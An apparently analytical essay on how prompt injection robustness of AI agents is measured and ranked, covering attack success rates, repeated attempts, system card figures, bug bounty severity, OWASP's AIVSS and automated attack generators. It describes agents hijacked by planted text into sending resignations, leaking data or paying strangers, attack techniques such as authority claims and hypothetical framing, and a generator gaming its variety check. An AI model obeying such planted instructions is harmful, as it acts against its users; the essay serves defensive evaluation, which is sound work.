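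Opus 4.5 showed the problem that worried Evtimov and colleagues. It was capable enough to find the page and complete the attacker's task, so the attack succeeded in 83% of cases. Opus 4.6 is more capable still, yet the attack succeeded less often against it, so greater capability does not have to bring greater vulnerability. Robustness did not consistently track capability in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena either, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

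### How the scoring goes wrong

Liao and colleagues used a program to check whether the attacker's goal had been achieved, and GPT-4o to judge whether the agent had tried to achieve it. Over the whole benchmark, attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded in 66% of cases, but the agent tried to carry out the attacker's goal in 92%.

The program scores the same outcome the same way every time, regardless of how the agent reached it. But it can only check what its author thought of. The check for a "Not Found" error on the Gitea project's page, for example, would count an outage that returned the same error as a successful attack. It would also count an agent as safe if the agent erased every file but left the empty project in place. Programs that check only the final state also miss every agent that attempted the attack but failed.

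A judge model can recognize those attempts, and harm that nobody listed in advance, but its errors are less predictable. The record it reads contains the planted text, so the attack may mislead the judge as well as the agent. For this reason, Liao and colleagues didn't let a model decide whether an attack had succeeded. A judge can also report an outcome that didn't happen. MUZZLE has optional program checks to prevent this, and a person confirmed each of the 44 successes. Manual confirmation removes false successes, but it can't recover attacks that the judge wrongly marked as failures.

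Some agents ask for permission before they act, so evaluators have to assume how the user would respond. OpenAI's Operator, an early computer-use agent, had both a confirmation step and a detector for planted instructions. Liao and colleagues first assumed an attentive user who would stop the agent at any warning from the detector, or at a confirmation request during the attacker's task, and attacks succeeded in 7.6% of cases. When they assumed a user who approved everything, the rate was 30.9%. Most real users are presumably somewhere in between, and a rate published without specifying the assumption could be off by a factor of four.

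### One attempt or a hundred

The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed, while ASR@k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. RedTeamCUA's main results use ASR@3, because Liao and colleagues ran each case three times.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independent of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So

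ASR@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63.4% chance in 100. A low success rate on a single attempt can therefore still mean a likely break-in by an attacker who can keep trying.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and scenarios aren't equally hard. Suppose an agent always falls for the attack in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The success rate per attempt is again 1%, but after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has still succeeded in only 1% of them. An attacker who repeats the same text also benefits only from the model's randomness. An adaptive attacker may improve the attack between attempts, and the success rate can then rise faster than the formula predicts.

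The formula can be far off, as results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that attacks on it in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the success rate after 100 would have been about 45%, so the rate for 100 attempts has to be measured directly rather than calculated from the rate for one.

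### The US government's test

In January 2025, CAISI tested new attacks and repeated attempts on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was then among the models that best resisted planted instructions (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*). The agent worked in AgentDojo's four environments, which cover office work, travel, messaging and banking.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the office environment. Red-teamers from the US and UK institutes then used some of the user tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, though they weren't designed for them.

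The model was the same throughout, so the 70-point difference comes entirely from the attacks. Because the model is now old and people wrote the attacks, the 81% result is weak evidence about current agents or about expanding attacks with language models.

In the second experiment, CAISI tested five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to only 80%, because some attacks hardly ever worked. This is one reason CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately.

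### How Anthropic reports its results

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests. Anthropic divides its tests for planted instructions into external red-teaming, a live bug bounty, and separate evaluations of coding, computer use and browser use against adaptive attackers. This is useful because a model can do well in one setting and badly in another, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

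Computer-use agents have become much more resistant to attacks since then. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview. Both models used extended thinking, in which the model reasons at greater length before it acts. In the browser tests, one of 148 attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview when it ran without safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, a later model, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on computer use.

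Anthropic says Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 more in resisting planted instructions than in any other area of agent safety. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, the best result so far. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what an attacker might try, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and real attackers don't choose at random.

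Small differences between models are even less informative. The Decoder reports attack success rates of 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 in Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, so the gap between them may well be noise.

Knowing the number of attempts doesn't help readers interpret a success rate if they can't tell what it is a percentage of. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites a 0.41% success rate for coding attacks on Mythos 5, with 200 attempts at each scenario. If attackers broke 0.41% of the scenarios, the model is extremely robust. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded, and the attempts were independent, attackers would have broken about 56% of the scenarios.

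Anthropic has released newer models than Opus 5. Resistance to planted instructions improved in Mythos 5.1, according to a commentary on its system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. The company released version 5.2 in November 2026.

### Why the rates can't be compared

Several teams have tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a computer, with very different results:

| Test | Attack and budget | Success rate |
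|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, no added safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Anthropic, no added safeguards | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Anthropic, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Liao and colleagues, 50 cases chosen for high success | Fixed attacks | 50% |
| Xiong and colleagues, 50 forum cases | One fixed attack | 16% |
| Xiong and colleagues, the same 50 cases | Up to ten tailored attempts | 54% |

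This model can look fairly safe or hopeless depending on which row is picked. In Anthropic's tests, the number of attempts allowed alone changes the result by about 61 points, and the safeguards change it by about 21. The two results for fixed attacks are 34 points apart, although both teams drew on RedTeamCUA. Liao and colleagues selected cases that had already succeeded against other agents, while Xiong and colleagues counted an attack only if the agent also finished the user's task, which excludes some attacks that caused the intended damage.

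Comparisons between models are sound only when these conditions match. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested six models and reports hijacking rates from 13% of tasks for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. These results support a ranking on those tasks and attacks, but they don't show that GPT-5 is safer than a model hijacked on 20% of tasks in a different test. Even within the benchmark, small changes to the interface or context made a large difference to the results.

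## Ranking attacks by reach and harm

An attack success rate doesn't measure how many agents will read the planted text or how much damage a successful attack does. If one attack makes an agent post a silly comment 20% of the time and another makes it empty a bank account 1% of the time, fixing the first vulnerability before the second is probably a mistake.

Averaging results over different goals hides differences in harm. In CAISI's hijacking tests, a harmless email and a ransom demand both counted toward the same average. Tests with a single goal can show which attack works best, but not which kind of harm to deal with first. Google's early automated tests of Gemini had this limitation because their only goal was to get the agent to email private information to an attacker.

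Teams have to choose which attacks to examine because automated testing can produce more successful ones than people have time to review. Google's staff used to spend five to 30 minutes or more sorting each Chrome bug report, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). At 15 minutes each, 10,000 successful variants would take 2,500 hours to sort.

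### Chrome's two priorities

According to Parker, Chrome's tests prioritize attack vectors with a broad reach, such as user-generated content on social media and content delivered through ads. They also prioritize attacks that could do lasting harm, for example through financial transactions or leaks of sensitive credentials.

A single ad or popular post can reach many agents working on unrelated tasks, whereas a malicious website reaches only the agents that visit it. The attacker needs only an advertising budget or an ordinary account to place the ad or post. Reach also depends on the browser. Chrome's full origin limits would hide many ads from the model by withholding embedded frames from sites unrelated to the task. The simpler version at launch presumably still let those ads through.

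Some attacks do more lasting harm than others. A user can close an unwanted tab or empty a shopping cart in seconds, but money sent to a stranger may be impossible to recover. The model has no direct access to saved passwords, but Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" for confirmation before a payment, so testers still have good reason to attack payments.

Google has published no weights or formula for combining the two priorities, so outsiders can't tell how Chrome's team would rank a widely seen ad that wastes users' time against a rare email that steals a password. The team should be able to estimate reach better now that people use the agent. In *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, Bawa (2026) wrote that the team was adjusting the agent's defenses based on real-world usage and had built more attack datasets to test them. Bawa does not say whether usage also affects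 which attacks the team tests first.

### A worked ranking with invented numbers

One simple way to combine reach and harm is to multiply three numbers:

expected harm = exposures × success rate × severity

Exposures are the number of times agents read the planted text in a million browsing sessions. Severity is the harm one successful attack does, on a scale where 50 is fifty times as bad as 1. All the figures in this example are invented.

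| Attack | Exposures per million sessions | Success rate | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1,000 | 1% | 50 | 500 |
| C | 400 | 5% | 20 | 400 |

Attack A has the highest success rate but by far the lowest expected harm. It succeeds twice per million sessions, while B succeeds ten times, so B would rank above A even if the two were equally severe. With the severities in the table, B's expected harm is 250 times A's.

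The order of B and C is much less secure. If a second assessor gave B a severity of 30 instead of 50, its expected harm would fall to 300 and C would move ahead. Both scores could be reasonable, because if B leaks a password, for example, the loss might be anything from a minute spent changing it to the user's savings. But A would overtake B only if B's severity fell below 0.2. This calculation is good at separating attacks whose expected harms differ by a factor of hundreds, but like others, I distrust it for close calls.

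The success rate is uncertain too. If testers saw B succeed once in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and its expected harm could be from about 13 to 2,700. Attacks that rarely work but reach many people therefore need many trials. Exposure estimates are partly guesses about what the attacker will do, since an attacker can buy more ads once one works.

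### Current failures and impact categories

When OpenAI trains new versions of the Atlas agent against its automated attacker, it instead prioritizes attacks that the agent currently fails to resist. This makes sense for training, since a model has little to learn from attacks it already ignores. But like a success rate, this criterion doesn't measure harm. The attack in OpenAI's demonstration made the agent send the user's resignation, which could leave someone without a job. An attack that only misfiled an email would get equal priority by this criterion alone if the agent failed to resist it equally often. OpenAI may weigh harm at another stage, but its post does not describe one.

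The resignation email also shows why reach is hard to judge from the attack vector alone. Each email reaches one inbox, but an attacker can cheaply send a million.

Workspace's staff could use the impact categories in their catalogue to put the most harmful attacks first, but Gavish gives no order among them.

### What Google pays for

Bounty rules put a price on different kinds of failure. The maximum of $20,000 for breaches of the Chrome agent's security boundaries dates from December 2025. The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025) lists three results of planted instructions that qualify:

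- The agent carries out a rogue action without confirmation.
- Sensitive data leaves without an effective chance for the user to approve it.
- The attack bypasses a mitigation that should have stopped it.

The first two depend on whether the user approved the action. An unapproved purchase is a rogue action whether it costs $5 or $5,000, although Google may pay different amounts for the two cases. None of the three depends on how many people the attack could reach.

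The maximum may have changed since then. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says Chrome's bounty has categories for AI features but gives no amounts. Google then overhauled the bounty in 2026. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that by May Google had cut Chrome's standard rewards because AI tools made it easy to write long, low-value reports. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* gives a new base reward of $500 for memory-safety bugs, with multipliers for how easily an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw. A full chain of exploits can still earn $250,000. Neither account gives a new maximum for the agent.

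Google's Chrome bounty already based rewards on both impact and report quality before it had agent categories. Under an older version of the *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, with its latest listed change in November 2024, a leak of user information could earn up to $25,000 if the report was good and the impact high, but at most $2,000 if the impact was low. High impact meant a direct path to exploiting the flaw, few or no preconditions, and significant harm to users.

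Google runs a separate bounty for its AI products. Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*, an aggregator's summary, gives base limits of $20,000 for rogue actions, $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data and $5,000 for helping a phishing scam. These amounts are a poor measure of harm because a bounty also has to be large enough to attract researchers. Used as severity scores, they would make a rogue action only four times as bad as helping a phishing scam.

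SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the bounty excludes prompt injections, yet Particle News lists a prompt injection that unlocks a smart lock as an example that qualifies. This is probably because Google pays for the harmful result rather than the injection alone.

For ordinary browser flaws, Google can use the *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The guidelines have four severity levels, from critical to low. Chromium aims to get fixes to all users in under 30 days for critical flaws and under 60 days for high-severity ones. The guidelines do not mention agents or prompt injection, and they treat reach quite differently from Chrome's agent tests. A critical flaw stays critical even if it affects only people who use Linux or accessibility features.

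### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a public scoring system made for agents. Version 0.8 of this system, AIVSS, dates from March 2026. It starts with a flaw's score under CVSS, the standard 0–10 scale for software vulnerabilities, and adds an amount for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × *M*

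*F* is the sum of ten factors, such as the agent's autonomy, its access to tools and its memory. Assessors score each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* runs from 1 for weak or absent mitigations down to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The attack's CVSS score is only 2.1. With *F* at 6.5 and *T* at 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. With no mitigation, the final score is 7.1, which falls in the "high" band that starts at 7.0.

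Small changes in judgment move this result:

| Assessment | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's example | 7.1 | High |
| One factor scored 0.5 instead of 1 | 6.7 | Medium |
| Partial mitigation (*M* = 0.83) | 5.9 | Medium |
| No known exploit (*T* = 0.5) | 4.7 | Medium |

Assessors may also disagree about the starting score. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, a security vendor's post in favor of the system, acknowledges that CVSS scores vary with the analyst. AIVSS builds on those scores, so its own scores vary too.

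The system also rates many problems near the top of its scale. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, it rates seven as critical and three as high, although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. All ten assume weak or absent mitigations, which raises their ratings. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a team with these ten problems would still have to decide which of the seven critical ones to fix first.

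An AIVSS score can't fill the severity column in the invented example either. OWASP warns that its scores only rank severity, so an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4, and multiplying a score by the number of exposures would produce a meaningless figure. The formula also doesn't include the number of users exposed. OWASP is working on decision trees to use alongside the scores, which would help a team use a severity band to make a decision for its own situation.

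The scores are more useful for deciding what kind of fix to make. In the online assistant example, 5.0 of the 7.1 points come from the agent's capabilities. OWASP advises restricting such an agent, for instance by giving it less autonomy or shorter memory, because repairing the underlying flaw would barely lower the risk.

### What a ranking by impact can miss

A ranking by expected harm places rare attacks on particular people too low. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* warns researchers that buyers of browser exploits may use them against activists, dissidents and vulnerable people. Suppose an attack on a dissident's agent appears once in 100 million sessions and works half the time. To match attack B's expected harm of 500, it would need a severity of 100,000. Few assessors would assign a severity that high, even if the attack could put someone in prison.

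Teams can avoid this by treating reach and harm as separate reasons to act, instead of multiplying them. Parker's wording fits this approach, since Chrome prioritizes attacks with lasting harm as well as vectors with broad reach. An attack that reaches very few people could still be prioritized. However, Parker's examples of lasting harm are financial transactions and leaked credentials, which don't cover a dissident's contacts or location.

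Small failures can also combine into a serious one. In the AgentVigil experiment, a planted review only sent the agent to an address the researchers had chosen. That does little damage by itself, but a real attacker could control the page at that address. Chromium's guidelines partly cover such cases. A chain of flaws can be critical even if each flaw is rated lower, and the medium level includes flaws that are harmful only in combination. The agent bounty's third category also helps, because it rewards bypassing a safeguard. But somebody still has to notice that the flaws fit together, which is less likely once a flaw has a low rating. At Chromium's lowest level, for example, a flaw no longer needs an assigned developer after 30 days.

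The objection that worries me least in theory and most in practice is that a list of priorities limits what testers find.

A search aimed at payments may well find a new technique that works for other goals, but it is unlikely to find a harm that nobody listed. The resignation letter, for example, involved neither a payment nor a password. OpenAI made self-copying text an explicit goal for GPT-Red only after the behavior had appeared and people had recognized why it mattered.

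Bounties partly address this problem because outside researchers don't have to follow the company's list. Chromium promises rewards for types of bugs that its rules do not mention, according to its FAQ. Help Net Security reports that Google has also started encouraging outside researchers to look for bugs that its internal tools are less likely to find. That policy covers Chrome as a whole, and Google has not published how many of the resulting reports concern the agent.

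Evidence of real attacks can also override a ranking. Under Chromium's guidelines, any flaw that attackers are already exploiting gets top priority, whatever its severity, and the team aims to fix it within seven days. This rule corrects a bad ranking only after attacks have begun and someone has detected them.

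## Whether expansion finds new kinds of attack or only new wordings

Teams can rank only the attacks they have found, and a large collection of successful variants may rely on very few tricks. If 10,000 variants use the same trick, developers who defend against it may still leave the agent open to others that nobody tried.

### Counting techniques instead of texts

Technique coverage is the share of techniques in a catalogue with at least one successful attack. Suppose a catalogue lists ten techniques, and a language model writes 1,000 successful attacks. If 990 use one technique and ten use another, coverage is 20%. Another 1,000 attacks would leave it at 20% unless one of them succeeded with a third technique. A technique that worked once counts as much toward coverage as one that worked 990 times, so coverage needs to be reported with a success rate.

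Many attack generators measure variety by wording instead. They compare the words in two attacks, or they calculate the distance between the attacks' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. A generator can score well on these measures without using any new technique, and so without raising its technique coverage. For example, Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that the developers of RL-Hammer found that their generator passed its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

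Testing many kinds of application does not guarantee varied attacks either. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest between AI attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. When the company grouped the 1,433 winning attacks, many had the same rhetorical structure in unrelated applications, such as an expense assistant and an agent that reorders industrial supplies.

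### Refining one seed or sweeping a catalogue

AutoPI, a system that Damianakis and Psounis presented in November 2026, tests whether a language model can produce working attacks across all 132 subdivisions of their catalogue, PIAtlas. For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a fixed seed attack. In what the researchers call a sweep, a model then writes one short attack for each subdivision. When an attack fails, a second model call diagnoses the failure, and the generator tries up to three more versions in the same subdivision. AutoPI stops at the first success and makes at most 529 attempts per scenario.

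The researchers compared this with a simpler strategy that repeatedly rewrites the seed without using the catalogue. The main test used 949 scenarios from AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as both the target and the attack writer. The seed was AgentDojo's standard attack, which combines five techniques and succeeded in 10.4% of the scenarios on the first attempt.

With the same 529 attempts per scenario, refining the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios and the sweep broke 42.9%. But the successful attacks from refining the seed used 20 of the 34 techniques, while those from the sweep used 31.

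Rewriting a seed does produce new techniques. The number rose from five to 20. But 99% of the successful attacks still contained at least one of the seed's techniques, so the new ones mostly appeared alongside the old. All 20 had appeared by the 100th attempt. Later attempts succeeded in more scenarios without adding a technique, while the sweep went from 24 techniques at the 100th attempt to 31 by the end.

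Running both the sweep and refinement broke 70.6% of scenarios, barely more than the 68.2% that refinement alone broke in a slightly longer run. But together they covered 32 techniques. A team that looked only at the success rate would probably have thought the sweep wasted computing time.

The seed was well suited to AgentDojo. To test a poor seed, the researchers used the same text on the 41 scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where it broke none. Refining it for up to 529 attempts broke 12 scenarios, and the sweep broke 14. When the researchers compared eight successes from each strategy, the refined attacks covered an average of 7.4 techniques and the sweep's attacks covered 8.8. A margin of two scenarios is too small to establish much, but it fits Yu and colleagues' earlier finding that searches starting from failed seeds succeed far less often.

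### Attackers that settle on a favorite

Damianakis and Psounis also ran three attackers built to maximize success. PIMiner, from *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), keeps a written library of strategies and, after each batch of attacks, has a model decide whether a success fits an existing entry or needs a new one. Climbing the Hill trains with reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant targets. AutoDojo does not support the hardest part of AgentDojo, so the table omits it.

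| Attacker, against Qwen3.6-35B | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques in all successes | Average techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 1 | 10.4% | 5 | 5.0 |
| AutoPI, refining that attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| AutoPI, sweeping the catalogue | 529 | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| PIMiner | 100 | 65.4% | 22 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 87.4% | 21 | 16.5 |

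Climbing the Hill found successful attacks in about twice as many scenarios as the sweep did, but over 99% of those attacks contained a claim of authority. A developer who trained a model on these attacks would mostly teach it about one kind of pressure.

The last column is the fairer comparison of variety, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. At 98 successes each, the sweep's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. The lead was larger, at 5.2 techniques (26.0 to 20.8), when the comparison covered only scenarios that the fixed attack had not already broken.

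Coverage can also hide how unevenly an attacker uses its techniques, so the researchers compared successful attacks in pairs. If *A* and *B* are the sets of techniques in two attacks, their distance is

1 − (techniques in both *A* and *B* ÷ techniques in either)

A distance of 0 means the attacks use identical techniques, and 1 means they have none in common. The average distance was 0.75 for the sweep, 0.60 for PIMiner and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. Some of this difference is because each of the sweep's attacks contains fewer techniques, which leaves less room for overlap.

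*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that attacks became more alike during training. Hypothetical framing accounted for 14.4% of an attacker's 541 successes in the first three rounds and 63.2% of 5,616 in the latest three. One training run ended with 79% of its successes in a single attack family.

The attacker continued to use its other methods. The number of successful attacks that worked by transforming the text's format roughly tripled, from about 290 to 880, but their share of successes fell from 53.2% to 15.7% because the total grew much faster. A team could therefore still get a fairly varied training set by sampling evenly across families. If it trained on every successful attack, hypothetical framing would dominate.

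Automated attackers differ in which techniques they use most. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each had only one success that used scenario framing, the PIAtlas class that includes hypotheticals. The three attackers in AutoPI's comparison together covered 28 techniques, six more than the one with the widest coverage. A defense that stops one company's automated attacker may therefore not have been tested on many of the weaknesses that another company's attacker would find.

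### How much the AutoPI figures can support

AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas, and the researchers measure its coverage with the same catalogue, so the sweep could look varied simply because it was designed around that list. As a check, Damianakis and Psounis compared the attacks' embeddings, which do not depend on PIAtlas. On the scenarios that the fixed attack had not broken, the sweep's attacks were also the most varied by this measure. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as the sweep's under one method of computing the embeddings and more varied under another.

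No one has repeated the comparison with a different catalogue. A sweep can show that a model can produce working examples of techniques people have already listed, but it doesn't count any technique outside the list. GPT-Red's discovery of attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning is better evidence that an automated attacker can come up with a new kind of attack.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, also assigned the technique labels. It read each successful attack in three separate calls, without being told the attacker or the intended technique, and a technique counted if the model found it in at least two calls. The calls agreed well at this level. However, the model's safety filter blocked about 5% of them, and the texts left without enough labels came mostly from PIMiner and Climbing the Hill. This removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's from the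 coverage count, so their counts may be missing a rare technique or two.

In the labeling, only 78% of the sweep's successful attacks contained the technique the generator had been asked to use. A team that organizes expansion by category will therefore overstate its coverage if it records the requested technique without checking the attack text.

The measure also favors attacks that combine techniques. On the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, PIMiner covered an average of 16.9 techniques in eight successes, while the sweep covered 8.8. The gap arose because a typical PIMiner attack contained five techniques and a typical sweep attack fewer than two. When an attack with five techniques works, it is hard to know which of them mattered.

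Too few attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant target in the study, to rank the attackers. The sweep broke six of the 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each, and the fixed attack alone broke four. The abstract's figure of up to 400% higher class-level coverage than rival attackers compares five classes with one, and the rival with one class ran on only 57 of the scenarios. The researchers left out the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of the cost.

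### Counting vulnerabilities in ASPIRE

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, mainly from Google, that looks for weaknesses across an agent's whole range of behavior, without a fixed list of attacker goals. It counts a different unit, the unique vulnerability, defined as a distinct combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and the environment where the planted text appears. For example, if the same injection method makes the agent send an unauthorized email from both a calendar event and a shared document, that counts as two vulnerabilities.

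A test counts as a success only if a program confirms that the harm occurred and the record of the run links that harm to the planted text. ASPIRE keeps failed tests on its map of the agent as places where an attack stalled, and He, Mitra and colleagues do not treat them as proof of safety.

ASPIRE divides the search between two components. Explore looks for consequences and environments that previous tests have neglected, while Exploit confirms known weaknesses and checks whether they occur elsewhere. Damianakis and Psounis report that when each component worked alone, Exploit succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while Explore succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

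The two searches have similar success rates, with Exploit's slightly higher, but Exploit found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. A team that compared only success rates could miss this difference and choose Exploit.

However, a single technique could produce all 81 of those vulnerabilities if it worked in nine places and had nine different consequences in each. ASPIRE's count is more useful to a developer who wants to know which parts of a product are exposed, while technique coverage is better for judging whether an attack generator has stopped producing new kinds of attack.

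The distinction also matters when a team evaluates a defense. According to Damianakis and Psounis, MELON removed 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities in ASPIRE's tests, PI-Guard removed 12.5%, and Spotlighting removed 7.3%. PI-Guard reduced the attack success rate the most. None of the three defenses reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once, so an attacker would succeed less often but could still use the same methods.

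These experiments used agents that call tools in simulated settings such as banking and travel, mainly with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the target. A browser agent reads from many more places, so there are more combinations to search. He, Mitra and colleagues put ASPIRE's cost at no more than $2 per vulnerability, but a long browsing task could easily cost more to run.

### The reward for new techniques in Gemini 4's tests

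Google also rewards variety in the system that red-teams Gemini 4, according to its October safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Damianakis and Psounis cite. The system earns rewards for finding fundamentally different manipulation techniques, not new wordings, because a search rewarded only for success keeps returning to what has already worked. OpenAI had the same problem when GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies early in training.

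How well this works depends on how the system decides that a technique is new. If the test is too loose, the attacker can earn the reward with superficial changes, as RL-Hammer did, and if it is too strict, a useful variation may count as a repeat. Damianakis and Psounis note that Google hasn't published how it divides techniques or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a new technique or how many the system has found.

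One cited result shows why Google might care. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. That fell to 36% when the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, disguising the source of the planted text.

Restricting the attacker to one technique raised its success rate from 40% of scenarios to 64%. The unrestricted search evidently tried the most effective technique too few times. A developer who saw only the unrestricted result, in which the model resisted the attacker in 60% of scenarios, would have thought the model considerably safer than it was.

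### A larger collection that gave a weaker defense

Variety matters most if developers train on the attacks they find. Zorz describes a study of this by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. It compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two attack generators trained by reinforcement learning. Wang, Yin and colleagues write that such attackers typically need tens of thousands of queries to the target during training, and that what they learn transfers poorly to other models. The goals in *PISmith* (2026) include getting a model to insert phishing links or promote products.

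The study ran both generators against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each generator's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

The PISmith-trained copy was trained on the larger collection but defended less well against unseen attacks. The most successful of these attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the RL-Hammer-trained copy.

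The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once a generator finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks. By the researchers' own measure, both collections added little variety after the early part of training, which would mean the additional PISmith attacks were mostly copies.

The test had only 40 tasks, so the 20-point gap is a difference of eight tasks. If the results are treated as independent samples, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 41 points, so chance alone could explain it. The same pattern did appear in three of the four setups the team ran, which makes a fluke less likely. The tasks were unusually hard to defend, because the team chose ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model. The 47.5% success rate therefore does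 not estimate how often an attack would work on ordinary tasks.

Even if the gap is real, the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety, because the generators also differ in how they learn and in which tasks they broke, and either difference could affect the training. A cleaner test would compare a narrow and a varied collection of equal size from the same generator. Still, the study is good evidence against the common assumption that more successful attacks must make better training data.

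The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the generator an extra reward for finding a new one. It then trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Standard attacks from AgentDojo succeeded against PIPETTE-trained agents in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that could revise their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The trained version of Qwen3-4B also completed a slightly higher share of ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% versus 61.86%), so its resistance to attacks did not come from completing fewer tasks.

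### What happened when the training attacks clustered

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of narrow training more closely. The system it presents, RETA, appears to be an earlier version of PIPETTE. It comes from the same three universities, uses the same small model and a 40-task test of the same kind, and has the same two-stage design, so its results should not count as independent confirmation.

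In a pilot experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on fixed attacks plus new ones from RL-Hammer. The new attacks clustered around two templates. Training lowered the success rate of attacks like those in the training set, but the rate for one unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Despite that rise, the average success rate across all the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training helped on average even though its examples were narrow. The model also became less useful, completing 49.5% of ordinary tasks afterward, down from 61.9%. The pilot shows that training on a narrow set of examples can leave a model just as vulnerable to a particular kind of attack, or even more vulnerable, while the average improves, and a team that reports only the average would miss this.

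He, Wang and colleagues then tested a reward for variety more directly. They ran RL-Hammer with and without the reward, divided each run into five phases, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the attacks from each phase. They then evaluated each copy on a family of attacks that had not been used in that phase.

| Success rate of the unseen attack | Trained on attacks from the first phase | Trained on attacks from the last phase |
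|---|---|---|
| Without the reward | 20% | 25% |
| With the reward | 50% | 20% |

Attacks from later phases made better training data with the reward and slightly worse data without it, which suggests that the reward helped. Attacks in the rewarded run also became less like those the team had already seen, as the reward intended. But the rewarded run started much worse than the other, which accounts for most of its improvement from 50% to 20%. By the end, it was only five points ahead, and its best result was no better than the other run's first phase.

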